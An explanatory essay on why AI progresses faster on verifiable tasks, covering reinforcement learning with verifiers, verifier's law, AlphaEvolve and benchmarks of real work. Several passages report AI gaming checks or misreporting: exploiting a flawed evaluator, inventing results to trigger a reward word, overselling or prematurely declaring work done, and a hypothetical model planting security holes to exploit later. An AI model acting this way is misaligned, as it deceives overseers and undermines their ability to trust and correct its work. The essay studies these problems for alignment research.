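# Whether hard-to-verify tasks are the real bottleneck for alignment and transformative AI

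## What makes a task hard to verify

AI systems have improved fastest at work that a machine can check, such as mathematics and well-specified software. Much other work can't be checked this way, such as choosing which experiment to run, weighing a strategy, or deciding whether a new AI system is safe to release. Some researchers expect this to hold back AI capabilities. The essay *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports a common argument that only time and real-world impact show whether a research idea was any good, so AI that can do research on its own is further off than its coding skill suggests. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is less doubtful. In an interview quoted in Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, he expects very capable AI within ten years and names tasks that nobody can verify as the main remaining uncertainty. Others worry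 more about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that AI agents doing safety research could produce work that looks convincing but is wrong. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, largely shares neither worry. His *Alignment is not solved* describes the automation of AI research as already under way and suggests that alignment research can be part of it even if the hardest judgment tasks stay unsolved.

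### How models learn, and where checking comes in

A large language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text and other data, piece by piece. The data supplies the right answers, so nobody has to grade the predictions. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge but does not by itself make it good at completing tasks.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a task many times, a verifier scores each attempt, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. The verifier can be a suite of software tests, a proof checker, an answer key, a person or another model. With any of the first three, the method is called reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. With people, it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, though developers seldom ask a person to score every attempt because that costs too much, as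 the blog essay *Rethinking Verifiability* explains. Instead, they usually train a second model to imitate the human verdicts and score the attempts.

Most scores are proxies, measurable things that stand in for what the developer cares about. For example, developers may use passing a test suite as a proxy for working software, or a reader's approval as a proxy for a correct report. Reinforcement learning raises the score in whatever way is easiest, and sometimes the easiest way doesn't achieve what the developer wanted. Good verifiers are therefore valuable, and Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* even claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

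A task is hard to verify when nobody can judge its results quickly, cheaply and reliably. This depends partly on what the checker has to work with. *Rethinking Verifiability* gives the example of competition mathematics. A checker with the answer key only has to compare two short expressions, but checking a bare final answer without the key is almost as hard as solving the problem. Developers use the key during training and rely on the skill carrying over to problems that have no key. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists checks that don't need a key, such as running a program, putting a proof through a proof assistant like Lean, or clicking a link to see whether the page exists.

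### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

The most common terms for this come from Leike, who places tasks on a range from crisp to fuzzy. In the version Bowkis and colleagues adopt, a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

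A fuzzy task can still have a correct answer. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) gives three examples: which of two assistant replies is better, whether a statement is true, and whether an AI agent's long series of actions harmed somebody. He treats each as a yes-or-no question with a true answer "out there". The developer usually has no access to that answer and has to build proxies for it.

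A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues use the example of recognising a bus in a photograph. Nobody can write down a rule that separates buses from lorries and trams at every angle and in every light. Yet almost anyone can recognise a bus in a second, and when one person makes a mistake, another will usually correct it. A developer can collect a million such labels and train on them with some confidence. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in the same class. If people give a reliable training signal on prose, then the good prose of current models is weak evidence that models can learn judgment in areas where people are unreliable.

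The bus example also shows that the definition is somewhat loose. It fits the first half, since nobody can state the criteria, but barely fits the second, since hardly anyone disagrees. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on testing AI with realistic tasks, instead defines a task as fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because success is hard to check even when the goal is clear. By that definition, the bus example is hardly fuzzy at all.

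Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute worry about a narrower class, hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. If someone had trained an AI system in 1880 to write physics papers, with the leading physicists of the day as graders, the graders would have agreed with one another and rewarded the wrong theory. On such tasks, human approval does not show that an answer is correct, and training a system on that approval will not make its answers correct.

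Few real tasks are entirely easy or entirely hard to verify. Bowkis and colleagues point out that automated red-teaming, in which an AI agent looks for bad behaviour in another model, seems well defined but involves judgment calls about which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read an ambiguous transcript, and what to put in the report. An automatic verifier for the final number leaves most of those calls unchecked.

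### Seven reasons a check fails

People call tasks "fuzzy" for many different reasons, so it is hard to know from the label alone what would help. A check can be expensive, slow, noisy or dangerous to run. There may be no agreed standard to check against, the people checking may all make the same mistake, or whoever produced the answer may be trying to fool the checker. More money or time would solve some of these problems but do very little for the others.

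The simplest reason a task can be hard to verify is that checking it is expensive. Suppose a developer wants to know whether AI-written code is good enough for a real software project, beyond passing its tests. According to *Benchmarking Real Work*, one of the best checks is to ask the project's maintainers whether they would merge it. Each answer takes a skilled person's time, which would be ruinously expensive if training needed a million answers. But the maintainers do know what they would merge, so a large enough budget solves the problem.

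Some tasks are hard to verify because their results take a long time to arrive. A strategy memo is hard to grade on the day it is written but much easier six months later, when its predictions have come true or failed. A laboratory could commission ten thousand memos at once and grade them all after six months, but it could not run ten thousand successive rounds of trial and correction, because each round would take another six months. To avoid the wait, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents on research projects that people finished after the model's training data ends, so that the examiner already knows the outcome but the model does not. This helps only with choices that somebody made. If the memo advised against a merger and the merger never happened, waiting will not show whether the advice was right.

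Leike gives an example of noise from OpenAI, where a team trained a critic model to point out bugs in code and tested whether it helped people judge code. The team took solutions already known to pass or fail a set of tests and asked people to say which were which without running the code or writing tests. This removed the verifier from a crisp task. People with the critic did better on average, but the results varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant.

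More graders and more test items would have narrowed that uncertainty, which is why noise is one of the curable problems. But adding graders does not remove an error they all share. Suppose each grader's score equals the true quality, plus a shared error *b*, plus a personal error with standard deviation σ that is independent of everyone else's. The average of *n* graders then misses the truth by *b* plus a random error of typical size σ/√*n*. A hundred graders shrink the random part to a tenth and leave *b* unchanged. For the bus photograph, *b* is close to zero. It was large for the aether, and hiring more physicists would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. An experiment shifted opinion because its evidence did not depend on what the graders already believed. So time can cure shared human error, provided such evidence eventually arrives and the mistake does no irreparable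 damage first.

Some fields have no agreed standard for judging answers. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) names philosophy, futurism and some forms of political debate as areas where people mostly have to rely on thinking about the question, and where humanity's record of reaching consensus is much weaker than in ordinary science. Hiring more philosophers produces more positions without settling which is right. A developer can always write a scoring rubric and train on that, and Leike thinks careful rubrics, revised whenever a model finds a way to game them, could get useful work out of automated researchers in some areas. But whoever writes the rubric is then choosing an answer to the disputed question without establishing that it is correct.

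The lack of a standard matters less when the fuzzy product is a means to something measurable. Charlie Griffin, a colleague of Bowkis at the institute, gives the example of a company culture document. It is hard to say what makes one good, but a firm can look at what happens to its profits. Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) is mainly about another obstacle, however: the most direct check may be too dangerous to run. Giving a new drug to patients is the most informative test of it, but a deadly drug would be discovered only after it had killed someone. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe but may mislead. In some fields, developers can move gradually from safer tests to more informative ones. A developer who wants an AI system that makes money can score it on a virtual trading account, then on a real one, then on the value of a whole company,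 with the financial and legal risk rising at each step. Money can pay for more steps and better proxies, but it cannot make the final step safe. Griffin worries that the alignment of very powerful AI may have no tests that are both safe and informative.

Deception is a different kind of obstacle because it makes the difficulty of checking an answer depend on who produced it. A reviewer of honest work can miss a fair number of faults and still be useful, since the faults fall more or less at random, but an author who wants a fault to survive will put it where the reviewer does not look. Leike raises the possibility that a capable model could slip subtle security holes into its code, a few at a time, to exploit later. Waiting for problems to appear is a poor way to find such holes, because they cause no trouble until somebody uses them. Money helps somewhat because it can fund tests in which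 people or models plant known flaws and count how many the reviewers catch, although Leike warns that it is difficult to make planted flaws resemble natural ones.

This problem can appear in a mild form even when a model has no hidden plan. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, says that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. An experiment that Leike describes suggests one way ordinary training can make checking harder. Models solved grade-school mathematics problems, and people had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was right. When researchers trained a model only to be correct, people became worse at judging its solutions. When they trained it alongside a "sneaky" model, which argued for wrong answers, and a small verifier that had to tell the two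 apart, people became faster and more accurate. The problems were easy and the models were small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to harder tasks, but the experiment shows that how easy an answer is to check depends partly on how developers trained the model that wrote it.

### When the attempts are the problem

Some of today's tasks may look hard to verify only because models are still bad at them, as *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests. It tested whether twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, could rebuild a 2018 experiment in which two programs argue over what digit an image shows, in front of a judge that sees only six pixels. Its author marked each model's three attempts against 14 requirements. When attempts were graded only as pass or fail, almost all of them failed until GPT-5, when the ability seemed to arrive all at once, but the number of requirements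 met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that a verifier could hardly have told them apart, so in 2023 the task would have seemed unsuitable for reinforcement learning.

This is a good reason not to treat "hard to verify" as a permanent label, but it is weak evidence about research judgment. The experiment had already been published, so the 14 requirements could be based on a known right answer. Nobody can write such a list for deciding which experiment to do next.

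### Why expensive checks should give way first

Amodei's examples of unverifiable tasks were planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing method CRISPR, and writing a novel. These are hard to verify for different reasons. A Mars mission is expensive, slow and dangerous to test, but everyone will agree on whether the spacecraft arrived. Laboratories can establish whether a gene-editing method works, given some years and funding. Readers may never agree on whether a novel is good. Because the obstacles differ, there is little reason to expect AI to get past all three at about the same time.

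Tasks that are hard to verify only because checking is expensive have the best prospects for early automation. A developer can pay for correct verdicts wherever the task is valuable enough, and can use a small number of them to build a cheaper verifier. For example, the developer could buy a few thousand of the software maintainers' decisions, train a model judge to predict them, and hold some back to measure how often the judge is wrong. Human feedback training already works in a similar way. Checking should also become less expensive as models take over parts of it, and *Benchmarking Real Work* proposes enlarging the capacity of judges so that testers can include fuzzy tasks. None of this works for a question like whether the aether existed, asked in 1880, because the developer has no correct verdicts to hold back and so can't find out that the judge is wrong.

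Anthropic's experience is at least consistent with this ordering. Its researchers spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and, by Leike's account, made little progress, for reasons they did not fully understand. But the ordering is a forecast with two weak points. First, a cheap judge only approximates the maintainers' judgment, and a model in training may find the cases where the two disagree. Second, paying a more expert person for a more reliable label works only while such a person exists, and Leike expects that to stop being true at some point as models improve. After that, nobody can reliably judge tasks that were once merely expensive to check.

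## Why AI improves fastest where answers can be checked

In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei named the link between checking and progress "verifier's law." *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. It also makes the bolder prediction that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

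Wei starts by comparing the work of producing an answer with the work of checking it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind Instagram, but any visitor can quickly see whether the site works. (A visitor can't see whether the passwords are safe, however.) Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. Some are much harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

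Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A developer can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check gives a graded score, so it can rank solutions to the same problem.

Wei gives no formula for combining these, so "proportional" in the law is best read loosely.

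### Preparing the check in advance

People can make a task easier to check by preparing something like an answer key or a test suite beforehand, though this doesn't always make checking trivial. In Wei's example, someone is asked to name a Dutch footballer. A list of famous players is enough to check many answers, but the checker still has to look up an obscure name.

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, depends heavily on this kind of preparation. The user writes an evaluator, a program that gives any proposed solution a numerical score. A language model then repeatedly writes variations on the highest-scoring programs found so far, and the evaluator scores each new one. One suitable problem is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. Nobody needs to know the answer in advance, because the evaluator can confirm that the eleven fit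 and measure the hexagon around them.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports results on more than 50 open mathematical problems, most of which took only hours to set up. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips.

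The quality of the evaluator matters a great deal. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. One was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster than the more obvious count of how many touched, because it rewarded near misses.

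In another problem, the evaluator had a flaw. The task was to find the smallest possible share of triangles for networks of every density. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 points, and the evaluator joined them with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better. But the true curve arches above a straight line drawn between two of its points. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the arches as possible, and got a score better than the proven optimum. The researchers noticed because a mathematician had already worked out the true curve, which would not have been available for an open problem.

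### One training step

AlphaEvolve uses its evaluator to search for a solution, and the language model inside it stays the same. Reinforcement learning uses the verifier to change the model. One common method is group relative policy optimization, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath paper. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break a step of it into four parts. The model answers the same question several times. The verifier scores each answer, usually 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The training program then compares each score *r* with the rest of the group to get the answer's advantage:

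advantage = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

Finally, the program adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly.

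When all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is common on hard questions. A model that is right 1% of the time will get all eight attempts wrong about 92% of the time. A graded score helps because it can give a nearly correct answer more credit than a hopeless one, even when both are wrong.

Checking also needs to be fast because each training step requires many answers to be scored. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), a small experiment at ETH Zurich, scored 256 answers at every step. A person who needed one minute per answer would take more than four hours to score a single step and more than five working weeks to score fifty. A program that compares two numbers can score each step almost instantly.

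### What a leaky verifier rewards

The formula doesn't depend on whether an accepted answer is right. Suppose only 1% of the model's answers to a hard question are correct, and the verifier accepts all of those and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 10 correct ones and 99 wrong ones, so about 91% of the reward goes to wrong answers.

Leaks like this occur in practice. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a bug in seaborn, a Python charting package, which mishandled missing values when fitting a curve. The test covered only the case where both inputs had missing values, so it passed an incorrect fix. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied stricter tests to 11,041 AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and rejected 19.78% of them. That figure is a share of accepted answers, so it should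 be compared with the 91%, not the 10%.

Training can still work even when 91% of the rewarded answers are wrong. If the verifier's mistakes are random, a correct answer always earns the reward and a wrong one earns it only one time in ten. In a large group, correct answers then have an advantage of about +2.86 and wrong answers average about −0.03, so the model still moves towards correct answers. Rad and colleagues show that, with random errors, learning goes in the right direction as long as the verifier accepts a larger fraction of correct answers than of wrong ones. They confirmed this by training a small model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted scores. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) also tested code and found that random errors at rates up to 20% left average results within one percentage point of clean training, though the confidence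 intervals allow for larger losses.

Training goes much worse if the 99 accepted wrong answers share a feature the model can learn to produce, such as a stock phrase. Each of them reliably gets the same +2.86 as a correct answer, and they outnumber correct answers about ten to one, so the model mostly learns to produce the phrase.

Egashira and colleagues tested this with sums of decimal numbers and a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to start with it but mostly still did the arithmetic. When the word was "python", the model learned to write some code and make up the result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% with a sound verifier. False acceptances that are rare at first can become common as the model learns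 to trigger them, so a low error rate measured before training is weak evidence that the verifier will be reliable during training.

Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and concluded that the damage from verifier errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find and repeatedly exploit them. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family and most of the tasks were mathematical. Still, it suggests that a small amount of noise matters less than Wei's fourth property implies, and that his list should give more weight to loopholes.

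### Checking while the model works

Checkable tasks help developers train models, and Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026) that checkability also helps the finished model do its work. The model can write its own tests, run them and use the failures to fix its code, repeating the process until its budget runs out. It can also add tests as it goes, or have several models write them separately so that what one model overlooks does less harm.

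A rough calculation shows why checking each step helps so much on long tasks. Suppose a project has 100 steps, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. Without checks, the project succeeds about 0.6% of the time. If tests catch every mistake and the model can retry, it finishes the project in about 105 attempts on average, instead of 100. Tests that catch only 90% of mistakes still raise the chance of success to about 59%. Real mistakes are less independent than this calculation assumes, and a model may fail to fix the ones it finds, but the gain is large even with imperfect tests.

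Greenblatt tried the approach on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years. After an hour or two of written guidance, the models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. They wrote low-quality code, often chose poor priorities, and tended to declare the work finished before attempting serious improvements. Repeated testing kept these faults from ruining the projects.

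The loop works well only when good tests are fairly easy to write and run, and when the work can be improved a piece at a time. Greenblatt gives distributed systems, in which many computers have to work together, as an example of software that is harder to build this way. Tasks that depend on clever new ideas also benefit less.

Greenblatt therefore sorts tasks into three groups. The top group contains tasks that the model can easily check by itself while working. The middle group contains tasks that developers can readily check for training or evaluation but that the model cannot easily check on its own. The bottom group contains tasks that are harder for anyone to check. Competition mathematics belongs in the middle group because only the developer has the answer key.

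Greenblatt's impression is that the gap in performance between the top and middle groups is much larger than the gap between the middle and bottom, though Greenblatt gives no measurements of either. If this is right, a better training verifier for a hard-to-verify task might improve performance less than AI's success in software would suggest, because the model would still have no way to catch its own mistakes while doing the task.

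Another possible explanation for the top group's success is that many of its tasks are easy to divide up, as a commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* points out. To copy an existing program, a worker can pick one failing test, look up what the original does, fix that one thing, and check that nothing else broke. A huge team could finish the project this way even if each person knew very little about it. The commenter thinks this explains success on the longest tasks better than reinforcement learning does, and Greenblatt broadly agrees. Tests still matter in this account because they let a worker change one part without understanding the rest. But being easy to check might help much less when a task is hard to divide.

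### Whether the law is circular

Wei's main evidence for verifier's law is that most AI benchmarks so far have been easy to verify and AI has solved them. This evidence is weak because the benchmarks include very few hard-to-verify tasks. Virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have agreed answers and quick, reliable checks that developers can run in bulk, and Wei thinks a benchmark without these would struggle to become popular. The list of solved benchmarks would therefore look much the same even if AI had improved just as fast on hard-to-verify tasks.

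One way around the problem is to have both an automatic check and a person judge the same work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, did this with 18 tasks from two large software projects. Its *Research Update* (2025) found that agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but wasn't usable as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) similarly compared automatic checks with the verdicts of software maintainers. METR does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit, since better prompting or human feedback might close some of it. But the gap is what Wei's law would predict, and the choice of benchmarks can't explain it, because the person and the automatic check judge the same tasks.

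Wei's prediction that AI will solve every solvable, easily verified task is harder to test. When AI fails at a problem, a defender can reply that the problem is impossible or that AI needs more time. Georgiev and colleagues do report failures on problems with known solutions. In one, AlphaEvolve had to build a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which certain running sums stay between −2 and 2. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve's progress slowed at about 200 terms, and it reached 380 after the researchers suggested a useful structure. These were short runs of a 2025 system, so they don't refute Wei, who allowed a few years. But they show that even when the check is exact, fast and graded, as it was here, a task can still need an idea that trial and error is slow to find.

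The cleanest evidence comes from experiments by Rad et al. and Egashira et al. that keep the task fixed and change only the verifier. In both, a bad enough verifier stopped the model from improving or made it worse. Gupta and Joshi describe one exception. A Qwen mathematics model gained 21.4 percentage points on a popular benchmark when researchers gave it random rewards, compared with 29.1 points for correct ones. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the model may have already seen many of the questions in pretraining. Models from two other families gained little or got worse under random rewards, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on a contest from 2025.

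## How far hard-to-verify work lags behind

One way to measure the gap is by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. METR estimates horizons with a standard suite of tasks, most of which a program can score. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that horizons on easily checked software tasks were about 20 times longer than on METR's suite, and thought well over 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about 4. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, horizons seemed to be a half to a third as long as on METR's suite.

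Multiplying these puts easily checked software 40 to 60 times ahead of ordinary company work. Horizons on METR's suite doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025. At that pace, a factor of 20 takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 doublings, or about 15 months, and a factor of two or three takes another four to six months, so ordinary company work would be a little over a year and a half behind. This conversion assumes that every kind of task improves at the same rate, which Greenblatt doubts. Horizons on easily checked software seem to be growing faster than the rest, and Greenblatt thinks judgment is improving substantially more slowly than general skill at working as an agent.

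All of these numbers are rough. Greenblatt's evidence was personal trials, a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself, and some then unpublished results. As of March 1, Greenblatt could only place the horizon on easily checked tasks between a month and several years.

The factor of 20 separates software that a model can test as it works from METR's tasks, which often only the examiner can check. A program can score most of METR's tasks too, so the factor doesn't measure the gap between checkable work and work that has to be judged. Greenblatt's estimate also leaves out software that needs new ideas. The factor of two or three for company tasks is closer to a comparison with judged work, and Greenblatt did not see it growing rapidly.

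### Mathematics and the choice of questions

AI's most impressive results on checkable work are in mathematics. *A beginning for mathematics* (Daniel Litt, 2026) describes how AI systems could not reliably add two numbers three years ago and now resolve major open questions on their own. In May 2026, AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Mathematics and the railway track* (Polemic Paine, 2026) reports that the proof arrived as Lean code that a machine had checked line by line.

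People still have to help check such results, because a proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the intended one. OpenAI's AI produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists the company appointed affirmed the computer-checked version, while the 1,147-page written proof had not been released.

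The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, argues that proof is only one part of mathematics and that there is "very little evidence either way" on whether AI can ask good questions. There is no benchmark for this skill and no reward for training it. Proving statements quickly would not make up for lacking it. The statements that fit on one line of a journal page outnumber the particles in the observable universe, so a machine that settled one every microsecond would never reach the interesting ones by working through them all. Even a perfect judge of which questions are interesting would be too slow if it had to look at every question. Mathematicians somehow find good questions while considering only a tiny fraction of the bad ones.

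Ord also tries to estimate how much of the work lies in the question. If it takes *k* bits to write down a theorem, the yes-or-no question it answers already contains *k* − 1 of them, and the answer adds only one. This shows that a great deal of selection goes into a question, but it doesn't measure quality, because a dull question of the same length contains as many bits. It also leaves out the work of finding the proof.

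Ord's historical examples are more persuasive. The main ideas of curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry required no advanced knowledge, and someone could have explained them to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. Founding a field seems to take a different skill from proving theorems within one, and AI has not yet shown that skill.

The proofs since August do not answer Ord's point, because people chose the problems. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) suggests that mathematicians prize open problems partly because solving one is the easiest way to verify that work is both new and interesting. The mathematical community has already judged that the problem matters, so the solver only has to supply a proof. Success on famous problems may therefore be an imperfect preview of AI research. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson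 (2026) describes proofs as a proxy for the human understanding mathematicians really want, and warns that the proxy loses value when a machine can produce the proof without the understanding.

A partial reply to Ord is that finding a long proof also requires asking questions, because the prover has to decide which intermediate results to aim for. Ord accepts that models may have picked up some skill at asking questions while learning to prove things. But an intermediate result can be clearly tested by whether it helps to finish the proof, and the founders of probability theory had no such test when they began it. Litt's premise is that AI will soon be far better than people at most or all aspects of mathematics, and Ord agrees that AI may reach the other parts of the subject "very swiftly". They differ mostly in what they expect, since neither has a measurement of how well today's models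 choose questions.

### Code that works and code that people accept

METR has measured the gap in software by comparing automatic test results with human verdicts. In a 2025 trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. It passed the maintainers' tests, which it could not see, 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge.

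Four of those 15 passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. Apart from faults in the code's main function, submissions that passed had about as many problems as those that failed, although four is too few to conclude much. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair a submission that passed, about a third of the time the original work took. The model therefore saved some labour, even though a reviewer would have rejected everything it produced.

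In a larger METR study in March 2026, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI contributions to three projects, which The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* names as scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review human-written changes and used the results to adjust for noise. After this adjustment, they would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the share they would merge was 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

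Poor judgment explains only part of this gap. According to a summary of the METR study, maintainers rejected some changes for bad style or quality, but others because they broke unrelated code or failed to do their main job. Better tests would have caught many of those failures. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to validate one particular change, and those tests may reject an equally good alternative. An automatic score can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

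More recent results are much better than those of 2025. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. The tasks and grading differ from METR's, so the difference between none out of 15 and 49.1% can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement. Still, a score near half would be surprising if models were unable to learn what maintainers want.

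### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects from a wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio, graphic design and data analysis. Human graders compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

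Better models account for only part of the rise. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that each agent behind the 15.8% figure had more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours of computing time per project. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. This review was a rough substitute for the tests a programmer can run, so some of the improvement may have come from making the work easier to check along the way.

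GPT-6 Astra's results are uneven across tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems with checkable answers, but the model matched the professional on only about a fifth of freelance projects. The percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless, but the model has almost no room left to improve on the mathematics test and a lot on the freelance test. Scores also differ among checkable subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts the model at 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 164 on its software index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

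### Which judgments failed at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which Epoch's researchers gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. They graded the results by hand, using the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

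In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). 22% of the runs ended without an answer, and Astra reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program could easily have counted the missing answers, but to catch the mistake, someone had to suspect that the experiment had caused them.

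The other failures also involved deciding what mattered. Models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still made an overcrowded chart that was hard to read, while Epoch's own designer made a simple one. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

Epoch published another round on November 17. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out key findings.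 They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to choose the best version would not have fixed the problem.

The finding that no model passed any task is less decisive than it sounds. Before the October results, Epoch had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail.

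### A ceiling or a lag

These results could mean that current methods will never produce good judgment, or that judgment is improving but isn't yet good enough for people to accept the work. Pass-or-fail grading makes it hard to tell which is true. On that grading, Epoch's trials show almost no progress in 2026. AI failed every task when the researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in February, and no model met the standard in October or November. More detailed scores show that Anthropic's best model rose from 65% to 82% between those last two rounds, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. This comparison is rough because the models may not be the only difference between the rounds.

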